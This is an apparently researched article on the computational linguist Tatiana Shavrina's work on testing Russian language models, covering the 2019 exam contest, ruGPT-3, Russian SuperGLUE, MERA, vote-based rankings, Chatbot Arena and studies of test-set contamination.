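# Tatiana Shavrina's public talks on testing language models and on AI ethics

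## Who is Tatiana Shavrina, and which of her talks are on record?

Tatiana Shavrina is a Russian computational linguist who builds and tests language models, programs that learn to write and answer questions by predicting the next words in large amounts of text. In 2018 she became a research lead at Sber, Russia's largest bank and a major technology company, and in 2021 she took a second post at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow. Her teams worked on ruGPT-3, a Russian counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, and on Russian SuperGLUE, the first broad public test suite for Russian language models. She has also lectured on testing these models and on AI ethics.

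Researchers in this field mostly test systems with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with hidden answers, which lets researchers compare systems under equal conditions. Its organisers usually rank the scores on a public leaderboard. They often also give the tasks to people, whose score is the human baseline.

Shavrina came to language models from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text. Her website lists work on the Russian National Corpus from 2011, a degree in linguistics at Moscow State University, then a master's and doctoral study at the Higher School of Economics (HSE). In 2017 she built Taiga, an open collection of Russian texts for machine learning, on her own. A year later, Omnia Russica combined all the sources she could get, totaling 33 billion words. She worked as a data scientist at the software company 1C for about a year before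 joining Sber.

The website's list stops in 2022, and her papers are a better guide to the years after that. *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2024) gives her affiliation as the Institute of Linguistics of the Russian Academy of Sciences. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, February 2026) lists her at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, which is her most recent known post.

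She still works on tests, now for AI agents that do research on their own. Her profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, lists her as a member of the group behind MLGym, a 2025 benchmark for such agents, and lists the MLGym paper among her own. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) lists MLGym's 13 tasks, which range from predicting house prices to playing the prisoner's dilemma. An agent has to write and train something that beats a supplied solution. AIRS-Bench uses a higher standard, the best result human researchers have published. When Lupidi and colleagues released it, agents beat that standard on four tasks and fell short on sixteen. Shavrina also still works in linguistics, and in 2025 and 2026 she co-edited the proceedings of a workshop on language technology for linguists who do fieldwork.

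### The exam contest of 2019

Two Russian events matter for her career. One is AI Journey, an annual artificial intelligence conference run by Sber, which includes contests and draws an audience from students to ministers. Belgorod State University, which had two successful contestants there in 2019, described discussions of ethics and an exhibition covering everything from smart cities to shops. HSE reports that at a later AI Journey, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko led a session on the achievements of Russian research centres.

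Data Fest, the conference of the Russian-speaking data science community Open Data Science (ODS), is more of a practitioners' event. In 2018 its largest hall held a thousand people. Speakers came from universities and from companies such as Yandex, Mail.ru and Sberbank (now Sber). Contest winners explained their solutions, and one session was entirely about failed machine-learning projects.

Sber and ODS worked together on the 2019 AI Journey contest. Entrants had to build a system to pass the Russian-language paper of the Unified State Exam, a school-leaving exam that counts towards university entry. ODS hosted the contest on its platform, where *Develop an AI that passes the school graduation exam* advertised a prize fund of 3 million roubles, plus 150,000 each for the best question solver and the best essay writer. Shavrina was the first author of a later write-up of the results, and three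 of her co-authors, the organisers Alex Natekin, Aleksandr Vatulin and Peter Romov, gave ODS as an affiliation.

*Humans Keep It One Hundred* (Shavrina, Emelyanov and colleagues, 2020) describes the exam's 27 tasks. Twenty-six have short answers that a program can mark. In one, pupils find the word with the wrong stress. In others, they decide where commas go, replace a word that the writer has confused with a similar-sounding one, or match sentences with the figures of speech in them. Some tasks offer a list to choose from, and others require pupils to write out a word or phrase. The last task is an essay of at least 150 words on a moral or philosophical problem raised by a passage, usually of fiction.

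The organisers followed the official marking scheme. Raw points run from 0 to 58, and an official table converts them to a mark out of 100. The conversion is uneven, with one raw point worth 3 and 27 worth 50. A pupil needs a mark of 24 for the school certificate and 36 to apply to a university. The average pupil gets 68.

Software first checked each essay for length, spelling and plagiarism, and any essay with less than 60% original text got zero. Three experts then marked each essay independently, and another expert stepped in when they disagreed widely.

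Past exam papers are easy to find online, so a test made from them would have favoured any system whose builders had collected the answers. Experts from HSE therefore wrote 60 new papers. The organisers used thirty for the public leaderboard during the contest and the other thirty to choose the winners. Teams submitted their whole program, and the organisers ran it on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and no internet connection, with a limit of half an hour for each request.

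Ninety-eight teams made 2,355 submissions. The organisers gave everyone a working starter system, which the table compares with the top three teams and the average pupil. The last row is a composite the organisers built from several teams' work.

| Entrant | Short-answer part (share of maximum) | Essay (share of maximum) | Mark out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' starter system | – | – | 30 |
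| Magic City (3rd) | 0.43 | 0.68 | 55.63 |
| Bilbo Bagging (2nd) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 58.47 |
| qbic (1st) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 59.77 |
| Average pupil | – | – | 68 |
| Organisers' composite | 0.69 | 0.68 | 69 |

The winning mark is uncertain, although it is given to two decimal places. Elsewhere, the same paper lists the best solution's score as 63 points. Belgorod State University also reported a top mark of 63, so people at the event may have heard that figure. With either mark, the winner could have applied to a university but would have scored below the average pupil.

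The organisers produced the paper's main result, a score of 69, by combining the best solver for each type of task, whichever team had written it. No contestant's system scored 69. It is unclear from the paper whether they chose the solvers by their marks on the same exam papers used to calculate the 69. If they did, the score is somewhat inflated. The essay marks are also weak evidence because they average only three topics, while the short-answer marks cover 30 exam papers. Shavrina's website describes the project as passing the exam "on the level of an average pupil", but only the combined score supports that description.

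The scores for single tasks are more informative than the totals. Systems did well where a dictionary or a regular pattern settles the answer, and badly on several tasks that require something closer to reading. The best solver for one spelling task, which asks in which of five sentences a given word is written separately from the word next to it, made no mistakes. The best solver for word stress got 97% of the available points. The best result was 63% for picking out statements that fit the content of a passage, 33% for finding literary devices in a text, and 30% for judging what kind of discourse a sentence belongs to.

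The essays show most clearly how the marks were earned. Magic City's essay share matches that of the best essay solution in the paper, a program that composed very little. It matched keywords in the passage to a list of themes, then joined randomly chosen templates for the introduction, the author's attitude, the agreement with the author and the conclusion. It then added the author's name and an argument from a collection drawn from textbooks and websites. The result was coherent, and original enough to pass the plagiarism check.

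Some teams tried text generators instead, including OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, and did worse. Their programs invented books and characters and made grammatical errors no person would make, and the experts marked them down heavily.

Shavrina and her co-authors conceded that some solutions were "pure engineering". Shavrina later said more bluntly that such a system imitates success in the exam without knowing Russian. On many individual tasks, hand-built rules had about the same error rate as general-purpose models such as BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Shavrina and her co-authors still preferred the general models because they carry over more easily to a reworded task, though the contest did not measure this.

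### ruGPT-3 and mGPT

Within a year Sber was training text generators of its own. Sberbank's *Sber has released the Russian-language model GPT-3 Large with 760 million parameters* says two groups led the work, one at SberDevices, its devices arm, and the other Shavrina's team, AGI NLP (artificial general intelligence, natural language processing). Her website calls her team leader of ruGPT-3, which fits that account if it means she led one of the two groups.

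OpenAI had published the design of GPT-3, and Sber used it to train much smaller Russian models. The first versions had 350 million and 760 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, compared with 175 billion in OpenAI's largest. The training text totaled more than 600 gigabytes and included Russian literature, Wikipedia, news sites, question-and-answer sites, program code and Shavrina's Omnia Russica. It contained about nine times as much Russian as all other languages combined, whereas OpenAI's collection was 93% English. Shavrina's team did much of the cleaning, removed duplicates and prepared the sets for validating and testing the models.

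The Sber team had to choose a type of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the words before it. OpenAI had alternated full attention with a sparse kind that takes less computation, but had not given the exact order. Sber trained one large model with a mixture and another with full attention throughout. The second took more computation, and the team meant to use such models to measure how much accuracy the sparser designs lose.

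Sber released the models for anyone to download and built that year's AI Journey contest on them. Adult entrants proposed uses for ruGPT-3 in business or public life. Junior entrants had to generate school essays in Russian, literature, history and social studies, a method that examiners had punished in 2019. Voicebot's *Sber Switches Salute Voice Assistants to Russian GPT-3 Model* (2021) reports that Sber presented voice assistants running on the 760-million-parameter model at the conference in November 2021. Outside developers also took an interest in the models. Ecosyste.ms' *Russian GPT-3 models*, a copy of the project's code page, records 2,091 stars (users' bookmarks) and 439 copies made for further work.

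mGPT, which Shavrina's website dates to 2022, applied the same approach to 61 languages from 25 language families. Its makers trained it on Wikipedia and on C4, a large collection of web pages, and released it under a licence that allows almost any use. The choice of languages is the unusual part. It takes in languages of the former Soviet republics and of indigenous peoples in Russia, for which few models existed. The team reported that mGPT could pick up a task from a few examples about as well as comparable models of the time, while covering more languages.

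### The talks on record

Shavrina's talks are much less fully documented than her projects. The earliest traceable talk is a keynote on the Russian SuperGLUE benchmark. According to *Russian SuperGLUE Creating a Language Understanding Evaluation Benchmark* (2020), a page on the conference video platform Underline, she gave it on 24 June 2020 at AGI-20, a conference on artificial general intelligence. Underline also offers slides and an automatic English transcript. The paper on the benchmark appeared at a different conference, EMNLP, a large one on language processing.

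Underline also lists her on a panel with five other people, "Intelligence measures, AGI Benchmarks and Evaluations", but gives no date. The panel was very probably part of AGI-20. Leonard Eberding, the first panelist listed, had a paper at that conference on the day of her keynote, according to the page for another presentation there, *How do you test the strength of AI?* (2020).

Four later entries on Underline present papers she co-wrote on mGPT; TAPE, a harder set of Russian test tasks; a method for testing what models have learned about the grammar of many languages; and Vote'n'Rank, which ranks systems using voting theory. Underline does not identify the speakers, but it lists Shavrina first for the grammar paper, although she is the last author in the published version, so she may have given that talk herself.

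| Date | Occasion | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2020 | Keynote, AGI-20 | Russian SuperGLUE | Slides and automatic transcript |
| Undated, probably June 2020 | Panel, probably AGI-20 | Measuring intelligence | Catalogue entry |
| Undated; papers from 2022 to 2024 | Academic conferences | mGPT, TAPE, grammar in many languages, Vote'n'Rank | Catalogue entries; speaker uncertain |
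| Autumn 2024 or later | Unknown | Evaluation of language models, AI ethics | 80 slides |

There is no known recording, slide deck or programme entry for a talk by Shavrina at AI Journey or Data Fest, and no known interview in which she discusses building ruGPT-3 or mGPT. Her organising and writing for the 2019 contest are well documented, but those records do not show what she told an audience.

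Shavrina's 80-slide deck, *LLM Evaluation*, is by far the fullest document. It covers the Turing test of 1950 through present-day rankings by user vote, and then the social effects of language models. The deck has no date or venue. It mentions o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, so this version cannot be older than that, though she may have given earlier versions elsewhere. The text is in English, but some slides still have the template's placeholder instructions in Russian. That suggests a Russian-speaking host or an older Russian deck, but isn't enough to identify the event.

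## How did she want Russian language models to be tested, and who took it up?

Shavrina made her case for testing in a 2021 article in *Voprosy Jazykoznanija*, a Russian linguistics journal. Her premise is that any intellectual task can be put into words. A machine can receive a physics problem, a riddle or a question about who did what in a news story as text, and answer in text. Linguists study how wording carries meaning, so on this view they can supply tests for artificial intelligence in general, not only for translation or spelling programs.

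She adds that a single test is easy to beat. Given enough training data, a system learns that test's regularities, and a high score then shows little about anything else. In the 2019 exam contest, one system had already earned good marks for its essays by filling in templates. She therefore wanted many tasks of different types, with the answers hidden from entrants.

The premise is easier to accept than it may look, because it requires only that someone can state the task and check the reply, not that people think in words. The argument depends more on its second step. A varied set of tasks protects against a trick that works on one task, but it helps much less if many of the tasks share a flaw, and critics soon found shared flaws in the benchmark she had built.

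### From the Turing test to fixed questions

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The result depends heavily on the judge, and a machine can do well by changing the subject. Shavrina traces the formats of modern benchmarks to later variants of this test, which replace the conversation with questions that have a right answer.

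One variant is the Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that refers to something different when a single word is changed. Another is the minimum intelligent signal test, in which the machine can answer only yes or no. Guessing gets about half the answers right, so over enough questions a machine with any real knowledge will score higher. A program can mark both kinds of question in seconds, and Russian SuperGLUE has a task in each format.

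These formats lack the open conversation that made Turing's test hard to prepare for. A system can pick the right noun every time and still be unable to write a sensible paragraph. This mattered little in 2020, when most systems on the leaderboard were built to classify text, but it mattered much more once people began using models mainly to write.

### The nine tasks

*RussianSuperGLUE* (Shavrina, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2020) published the nine tasks together with human scores, code for running models and a leaderboard. The table uses the task groups and test sizes from *Методы оценивания языковых моделей в задачах понимания естественного языка*, the thesis of Maria Tikhonova, a *RussianSuperGLUE* co-author who wrote the evaluation code. The scores are from the leaderboard in May 2021, as recorded in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks*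 (Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues, 2021). RCB, MuSeRC and RuCoS have two measures each, and the table gives their average.

| Task | Group | What the system has to do | Test items | People | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERRa | Inference | Decide whether one text follows from another | 3,198 | 0.920 | 0.871 |
| RCB | Inference | Decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither | 438 | 0.691 | 0.499 |
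| PARus | Common sense | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 500 | 0.982 | 0.908 |
| RUSSE | Common sense | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 18,892 | 0.805 | 0.729 |
| DaNetQA | World knowledge | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 805 | 0.915 | 0.917 |
| MuSeRC | Reading | Mark every correct answer to a question about a passage | 322 | 0.613 | 0.880 |
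| RuCoS | Reading | Fill a gap in a sentence with a name from a news story | 7,257 | 0.910 | 0.922 |
| RWSD | Logic | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 154 | 0.840 | 0.669 |
| LiDiRus | Diagnostic | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 1,104 | 0.626 | 0.231 |

LiDiRus has its own scale, on which guessing gets 0 and a perfect set of answers gets 1. It is the only task with no training examples. Its makers labelled the sentences with 33 linguistic features, such as negation, so researchers can see which ones a model handles badly.

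The 2020 paper describes the benchmark as developed from scratch for Russian, but this is true of only part of it. Professional translators and linguists produced LiDiRus from the English original and kept its grammatical features intact, which allows comparison between languages. RWSD is also a translation, but RuCoS comes from Russian news. A program generated its questions from articles, and the makers then filtered the texts by word frequency and checked the rest by hand.

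For eight of the tasks, entrants received training and validation examples with answers. They ran their systems on the test questions and uploaded the predictions to the website, which held the test answers. The total score is the average of the nine task scores, weighted equally. If a task has two measures, its score is the average of the two. Because the tasks have different numbers of test questions, one answer about a pronoun counts as much as roughly 120 answers about word meaning.

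### The cup and the suitcase

In one example from the benchmark's pronoun task, a cup does not fit into a brown suitcase because "it" is too large, and the system has to decide whether "it" refers to the suitcase. The right answer is "false", but changing "large" to "small" makes it "true". Grammar and word order don't help, because the Russian words for cup and suitcase are both masculine and take the same pronoun, and the two sentences differ only in the last word. A reader gets the answer from knowing that a large thing will not fit into a small one.

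People answered 84% of these questions correctly, but no system then on the leaderboard had shown that it could solve the task. The best systems got 66.9%, the same score as a program that always answers "false", because "false" was the right answer about 67% of the time. Iazykova and colleagues found that score for Google's multilingual T5, several versions of BERT and two of the smaller ruGPT-3 models. The systems that did vary their answers scored lower, including ruGPT-3 XL at 64.9%.

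Shavrina's 2021 article includes an early table of total scores, now mainly of historical interest. People scored 0.811 and the best system scored 0.679. ruGPT-3 XL scored 0.535 in a few-shot setting, where a model gets a few worked examples instead of training on the task.

The 13-point gap between people and the best system was very uneven across tasks. On the reading tasks and the yes/no questions, the best results already matched or exceeded those of people. People were easy to beat in MuSeRC because they marked the complete set of right answers for only 42% of questions. On pronouns and in the diagnostic set, systems were far behind.

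### What version 1.1 repaired

These figures are from version 1.1 of the benchmark, which Sber announced in late 2020, soon after the first version was presented at EMNLP. According to RUSSOFT's *Sber upgrades ranking of Russian neural networks*, Sber's AI team worked on it with Huawei and HSE. They revised and expanded the tasks on question answering and meaning, added ready-made code for testing more kinds of model, and made the ranking more reliable.

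The word-meaning task, RUSSE, shows most clearly why a repair was necessary. Mikhailov (2023) reports in *Benchmarking Transformer Language Models on Natural Language Understanding Tasks* that models beat people on it in the first evaluation, though they lost on most other tasks. Once models beat people on a task, it no longer measures progress towards human level. In version 1.1 people were ahead again, by 0.805 to 0.729. Tikhonova adapted the evaluation code to the changed tasks and to newer models. A connected project, MOROCCO, began to measure how fast each model runs and how much memory it needs.

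The revision left other weaknesses. Iazykova and colleagues, three at HSE (one of whom also listed Sberbank as an affiliation) and one at the University of Oslo, tested version 1.1 using hand-written rules and no trained language model. They looked for patterns in the training examples, tried them on the validation examples and then submitted the resulting answers to the leaderboard.

Most of the rules were crude. In the yes/no task, one rule was to answer "no" to any question that began with the Russian for "does it belong to", which was right every time in the validation set. Another was to answer "no" to any question longer than five words, which was right 71% of the time. Where no rule applied, the program gave the most common answer.

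This program scored 0.468 overall. It beat the smallest ruGPT-3, roughly matched the medium one, and came within seven points of the few-shot result for ruGPT-3 XL. But its rules did badly on RuCoS, MuSeRC and PARus, and Iazykova and colleagues accepted that large models had probably learned something about Russian to do well on those tasks.

They had no direct proof that the models used the same shortcuts, but argued that this was the simplest explanation, since other researchers had found BERT doing so in English. That seems reasonable for tasks where a model and a word count get similar scores, but much less so for the top of the leaderboard, where the best system scored 21 points higher than the rules.

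The result qualifies Shavrina's argument in one respect, because hiding the test answers stops entrants from looking them up but doesn't remove patterns that the training examples and the test share. Iazykova and colleagues recommended rebalancing the answers, removing the most obvious cues, and listing the score for always giving the most common answer alongside the other scores on the leaderboard. Visitors could then have compared the 0.669 on the pronoun task with that baseline.

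In the announcement of version 1.1, Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's executive board, described the benchmark in much grander terms, comparing its tasks to an IQ test and presenting the scores as a measure of progress towards artificial general intelligence.

### Who used it

In a presentation on 2 November 2023, Vladislav Mikhailov, who co-wrote the 2020 paper and built RuCoS, said there had been more than 2,000 private submissions, presumably ones that entrants scored without publishing the result. He also showed that the human lead in the total score had shrunk from 25.8 points to 4.9.

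The first figure may be too high for Russian SuperGLUE alone. In his thesis, *Эталонное тестирование языковых моделей на задачах понимания естественного языка*, Mikhailov gives the same total for three benchmarks combined: Russian SuperGLUE, a test of whether sentences are acceptable Russian, and a contest in detecting machine-written text. Together, their public leaderboards ranked more than 90 systems. The contest had only 38 submissions, so it hardly affects the total, but the acceptability test could account for more. The total also counts submissions, and one team tuning a model can easily make dozens.

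There is better evidence that the gap narrowed. People's lead of 13 points in May 2021 falls between Mikhailov's two figures, although the starting figure of 25.8 probably comes from the first version of the tasks, so the revision may account for some of the early change. The gap closed fastest on RuCoS, where the first models scored more than 58 points below people and the best result by May 2021 was about level with them.

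Much of the documented use comes from people who contributed to the benchmark. Sber's own models were on the leaderboard from early on, two co-authors included the benchmark in their theses, and Tikhonova's code became the standard way to run a model on the tasks. Huawei and HSE are partners in version 1.1, so they are not outsiders either.

The best evidence of outside interest is the presence of models from Yandex, a Russian technology company that competes with Sber in AI. Mikhailov names two of them, RuLeanALBERT and YaLM, among the best on the reading tasks, along with FRED-T5 from SaluteDevices, as Sber's devices arm was later called. The critique by Iazykova and colleagues also shows interest in the benchmark. They called it the first standardised set of its kind for Russian, thanked its creators, and sent the maintainers a long list of annotation errors.

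None of this use has a clear link to a talk by Shavrina. Iazykova and colleagues worked from the published datasets and the leaderboard. Their code folder has "2020_HACK" in its name, so the project may have begun at a hackathon rather than a talk. Shavrina's co-authors also gave a good share of the talks on the benchmark. Mikhailov and Tikhonova both list the November 2020 EMNLP presentation among their own talks. Mikhailov also lists an HSE seminar, and Tikhonova presented version 1.1 in 2021 at Dialogue, a computational linguistics conference. Some of the teams that submitted models may have first heard of the benchmark from Shavrina, at her AGI-20 keynote or elsewhere, but a count of submissions cannot show that.

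### MERA and the tests that followed

By 2023, several of Russian SuperGLUE's creators considered it out of date. Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues (2024) wrote in *MERA* that models were outperforming the average person on more and more Russian SuperGLUE tasks. The benchmark also didn't test newer abilities, such as expert knowledge of science or writing code. They named the pronoun task as one of the few that were still hard.

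Their replacement has 21 tasks. Eleven are general problems in areas such as arithmetic, logic and common sense, six resemble exams or need specialist knowledge, and four concern ethics and do not count towards the total score. Eight of the tasks come from benchmarks that Shavrina co-wrote, three of them (PARus, RCB and RWSD) from Russian SuperGLUE and five from TAPE. One of the exam tasks uses the same Unified State Exam as the 2019 contest.

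MERA also forbids training on its data. Entrants to Russian SuperGLUE could train a system on thousands of examples of a task, from which it could learn shortcuts. In MERA, a model gets a written instruction and between zero and five worked examples, all fixed in advance by the organisers. For most questions with a set list of answers, the software adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each piece of a possible answer, and takes the answer with the highest sum. This keeps a model from losing points over a stray comma. For the other tasks, the model writes its answer out.

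Before a score becomes public, experts check the log files to see whether it can be reproduced. The total score is still an average across tasks, as in Russian SuperGLUE. Fenogenova and colleagues tested 19 openly available models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that they scored far below people.

The project formally belongs to the AI Alliance, an association of Russian technology companies and researchers. The paper stresses its independence, but 16 of the 20 authors gave SaluteDevices as an affiliation. Shavrina is not an author, though four of the 20 had worked on Russian SuperGLUE.

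Sber used its AI Journey conference to promote common tests for Russian models. According to AI Alliance, MERA was first presented there in 2023, before the team took the method to ACL, a leading academic conference on computational linguistics. On another occasion at AI Journey, Vedyakhin, a bank executive, announced the Alliance's plans for a library of standard metrics and benchmarks.

Companies outside Sber have had a larger part in MERA's extensions. According to AI Alliance (2024), a new version in September 2024 added improved datasets and results for dozens more models, including OpenAI's. MERA Industrial followed in June 2025, with tests for particular industries. MERA Code came out that July, and AI Alliance (2025) lists T-Bank, the telecoms company Rostelecom, MWS AI (part of the telecoms group MTS) and several universities among its builders. It covers eight programming languages,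 and www1.ru's *MERA Code* (2025) explains that the platform runs each program in isolation instead of only comparing its text with a reference answer. In September 2025 MWS AI, Sber and ITMO University added SWE-MERA, a changing set of tasks closer to everyday software development.

POLLUX, also from 2025, partly returns to the freer testing that fixed questions had replaced. It gives models open-ended writing tasks in Russian, and other language models can grade the results against detailed criteria.

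The text tests have since been replaced again. In July 2026 AI Alliance opened a separate leaderboard for reasoning, with four sets of mathematical and logical problems. On 1 September it launched MERA Text 2.0, which has 12 new private tests, including some on Russian culture and some for agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps).

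## Why did she come to doubt benchmark scores and "emergent" abilities?

Russian SuperGLUE and MERA both rank models by their average score across tasks, and Shavrina already had reason to distrust such averages in 2021. Her article that year reproduces results from SuperGLUE, the English benchmark that Russian SuperGLUE follows. DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model, had just passed people on average score, 90.3 to 89.8, but it scored below them on five of the eight tasks.

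| SuperGLUE task | People | DeBERTa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC: mark every correct answer about a passage | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD: fill a gap in a news story | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| CB: does a text support, contradict or leave open a statement? | 97.4 | 96.7 | −0.7 |
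| COPA: cause and effect | 100.0 | 98.4 | −1.6 |
| WiC: word meaning | 80.0 | 77.5 | −2.5 |
| WSC: pronouns | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| Average | 89.8 | 90.3 | +0.5 |

The news that a machine had overtaken people at understanding English depended on one reading task, MultiRC. Half of the score there comes from marking every right answer to a question, and people tend to miss an option. They marked every right answer for 52% of questions, while DeBERTa did so for 64%. Without MultiRC, people lead DeBERTa by 93.1 to 92.3.

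### Ranking by vote

Shavrina later co-wrote a paper that replaces the average with an election. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, treat each task as a voter and each system as a candidate. An average assumes that a point on one task is worth a point on any other, and that a very good result makes up for a bad one. A vote needs only the order in which the systems finished. Their example has four systems and five tasks:

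| Place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | A | B | C | D |
| 2nd | B | C | D | B | B |
| 3rd | C | D | C | D | C |
| 4th | D | B | A | A | A |

Counting first places makes A the winner, with two. The Borda rule gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, so B wins with 9 points, followed by C with 8, D with 7 and A with 6. B also beats each other system on three of the five tasks. But C is the best choice for a user who mainly wants to avoid bad failures, because it is the only system that never comes last.

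Rofin and colleagues then applied voting rules to 22 entries on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, including the human baseline. The baseline had by then fallen to fourth by average score, but it came first under three of the rules: counting first places, the Dowdall rule (a second place is worth half a first, a third place a third, and so on), and the Copeland rule (head-to-head victories minus defeats). Under another rule it tied with ERNIE, which led by average score. The Borda rule, however, gave much the same top six as the average.

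Concluding from these scores that people are still ahead is therefore no safer than concluding that machines have overtaken them. Rofin and colleagues concede that there is no correct ranking to check the rules against. The rules also ignore the size of a gap, so DeBERTa's nine-point lead on MultiRC counts for no more than its 0.4-point deficit on RTE. Adding a new entry can reverse the order of two systems already on the list, which cannot happen with an average. Counting first places also left 17 of the 22 entries tied.

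The method is more convincing as a way to make users state their priorities. In one trial, Rofin and colleagues compared seven models, giving a weight of 0.4 to accuracy, 0.3 to compute use and 0.3 to social bias. DeBERTa had the best average accuracy but fell to fifth under a weighted Borda count, while DistilBERT, a much smaller model, rose from sixth to first.

### Why people came back as judges

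One slide in Shavrina's 80-slide lecture covers the history of measurement, from the Turing test through perplexity (how well a model predicts a reference text) and single tasks to benchmarks and collections of benchmarks. The slide ends with "This is all not enough now!"

Her doubts come from how developers now build models. After a model has learned to predict the next word, they train it on instructions and dialogues, then adjust it using simulated human judgements of its answers. She summarises this as giving the model all the variety of human experience, then the best of it, then values. A test made for the first stage can miss what the later stages change. She argues that if developers put human values into a model, the evaluation has to include them too. Automatic measures that track human judgement help, she adds, but real people still have to check.

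Her main example is Chatbot Arena, a site where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the chance that the first one wins is 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. Each vote moves points from the loser to the winner, and more points move when the lower-rated model wins.

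Arena ratings have an advantage over a fixed test, because users keep writing new questions and there is no answer key to leak. But they share a weakness with Turing's test: they depend on the judge, who may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. Shavrina called such ratings "likability metrics", put the arena's biases on her agenda, and recommended using the ratings together with benchmark results. She also pointed out that even engineers who build text generators can struggle to recognise a short machine-written sentence, since a simple statistical program can reproduce common phrases.

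### Four meanings of "emergent"

In the same lecture, Shavrina asks whether large models gain abilities that nobody gave them, and she compares four definitions of emergence. Bommasani and colleagues (2021) call a property emergent if a model has it without explicit training, and they cite GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Deshpande and colleagues (2023) use the word for what a model learned from its pretraining data. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who doubt the phenomenon, describe it as a sudden jump at a model size nobody could foresee.

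The same evidence can support one of these claims and undermine another. Suppose a model learned to translate from translated sentences in its training text. That would count against emergence in Bommasani's sense but fit Deshpande's. Whether the ability is emergent in Wei's sense would depend on a comparison of models of different sizes.

Shavrina first gives the case for emergent abilities. Researchers had declared 137 of them, from playing chess to knowing Swahili proverbs. She says that some, such as checking facts and reasoning, "cannot be explained by memorizing examples from training". She also mentions a defence of models whose answers vary in quality, which is that people's answers vary too. The count of 137 is weak evidence, since it measures how often researchers used the word "emergent". The point about memorising is serious, but it depends on knowing what was in the training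 text.

### The three studies she relied on

Her case against emergence is mostly about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers. The claims about it on her slides are often stronger than those in the papers they are based on.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, checked whether a model had memorised a published test by comparing the probability it gives to the questions in their published order with the probability it gives to shuffled versions. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that was never trained on the file should not systematically favour it. The method splits the test into blocks. For each block, it takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the original order and subtracts the average logarithm for shuffled orders. A statistical test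 then checks whether the mean difference across blocks is above zero.

To test the method, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text in which they had planted ten test sets, each between one and 100 times. The method missed all three sets planted once. It detected every set planted ten times or more, with p-values (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) of about 2 in 100 billion or lower. In another experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

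Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks, using as a control a medical model that could not have seen the tests. They found little evidence of widespread contamination. The exception was Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. However, the results table has 38 p-values, and at least one would be that low by chance about 4% of the time. They describe the result as being at the boundary of significance and do not call it proof.

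Shavrina writes on her slide that "Arc challenge" was "definitely included" in Mistral's training, more than ten times. The paper's result is for ARC-Easy, is not definite, and doesn't include a number of copies. She also describes the method as comparing how well a model solves the questions in each order, but it compares the probability the model assigns to the text in each order. A positive result shows that the model was trained on the test, but not how many of its right answers are due to that.

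For her next argument, she cited *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, hid one of the wrong options, and asked the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject shouldn't usually be enough to reproduce the exact wording of a wrong answer. ChatGPT reproduced the missing option 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%.

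On her slide, Shavrina concludes that "MMLU is leaked!" and gives only the 52% figure. Leakage is the most likely explanation for many of those matches, but probably not all, because anyone can guess the missing option when the visible ones are "increases" and "stays the same". Deng and colleagues refer more cautiously to "potential contamination".

In the remaining study, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM could translate, although its developers had never set out to teach it to. The researchers found that 1.4% of the training passages mixed English with another language and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation. In total, the passages contained more than 30 million translated pairs across 44 languages.

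They then trained small versions of PaLM with and without the passages containing translations. The table shows the models' BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model size | Worked examples in the prompt | All data | Without translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | None | 12.5 | 5.1 |
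| 1 billion parameters | Five | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters | None | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | Five | 30.4 | 27.4 |

Shavrina tells her audience that if researchers removed the translations and retrained "the model", its translation would get significantly worse. Nobody retrained PaLM itself, and the loss was much smaller in the larger of the two small models. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on text that the software had classed as English still scored 25.9 when given five examples, probably helped by foreign text that the software had missed. Briakou and colleagues conclude that translated text partly explains the ability of smaller models.

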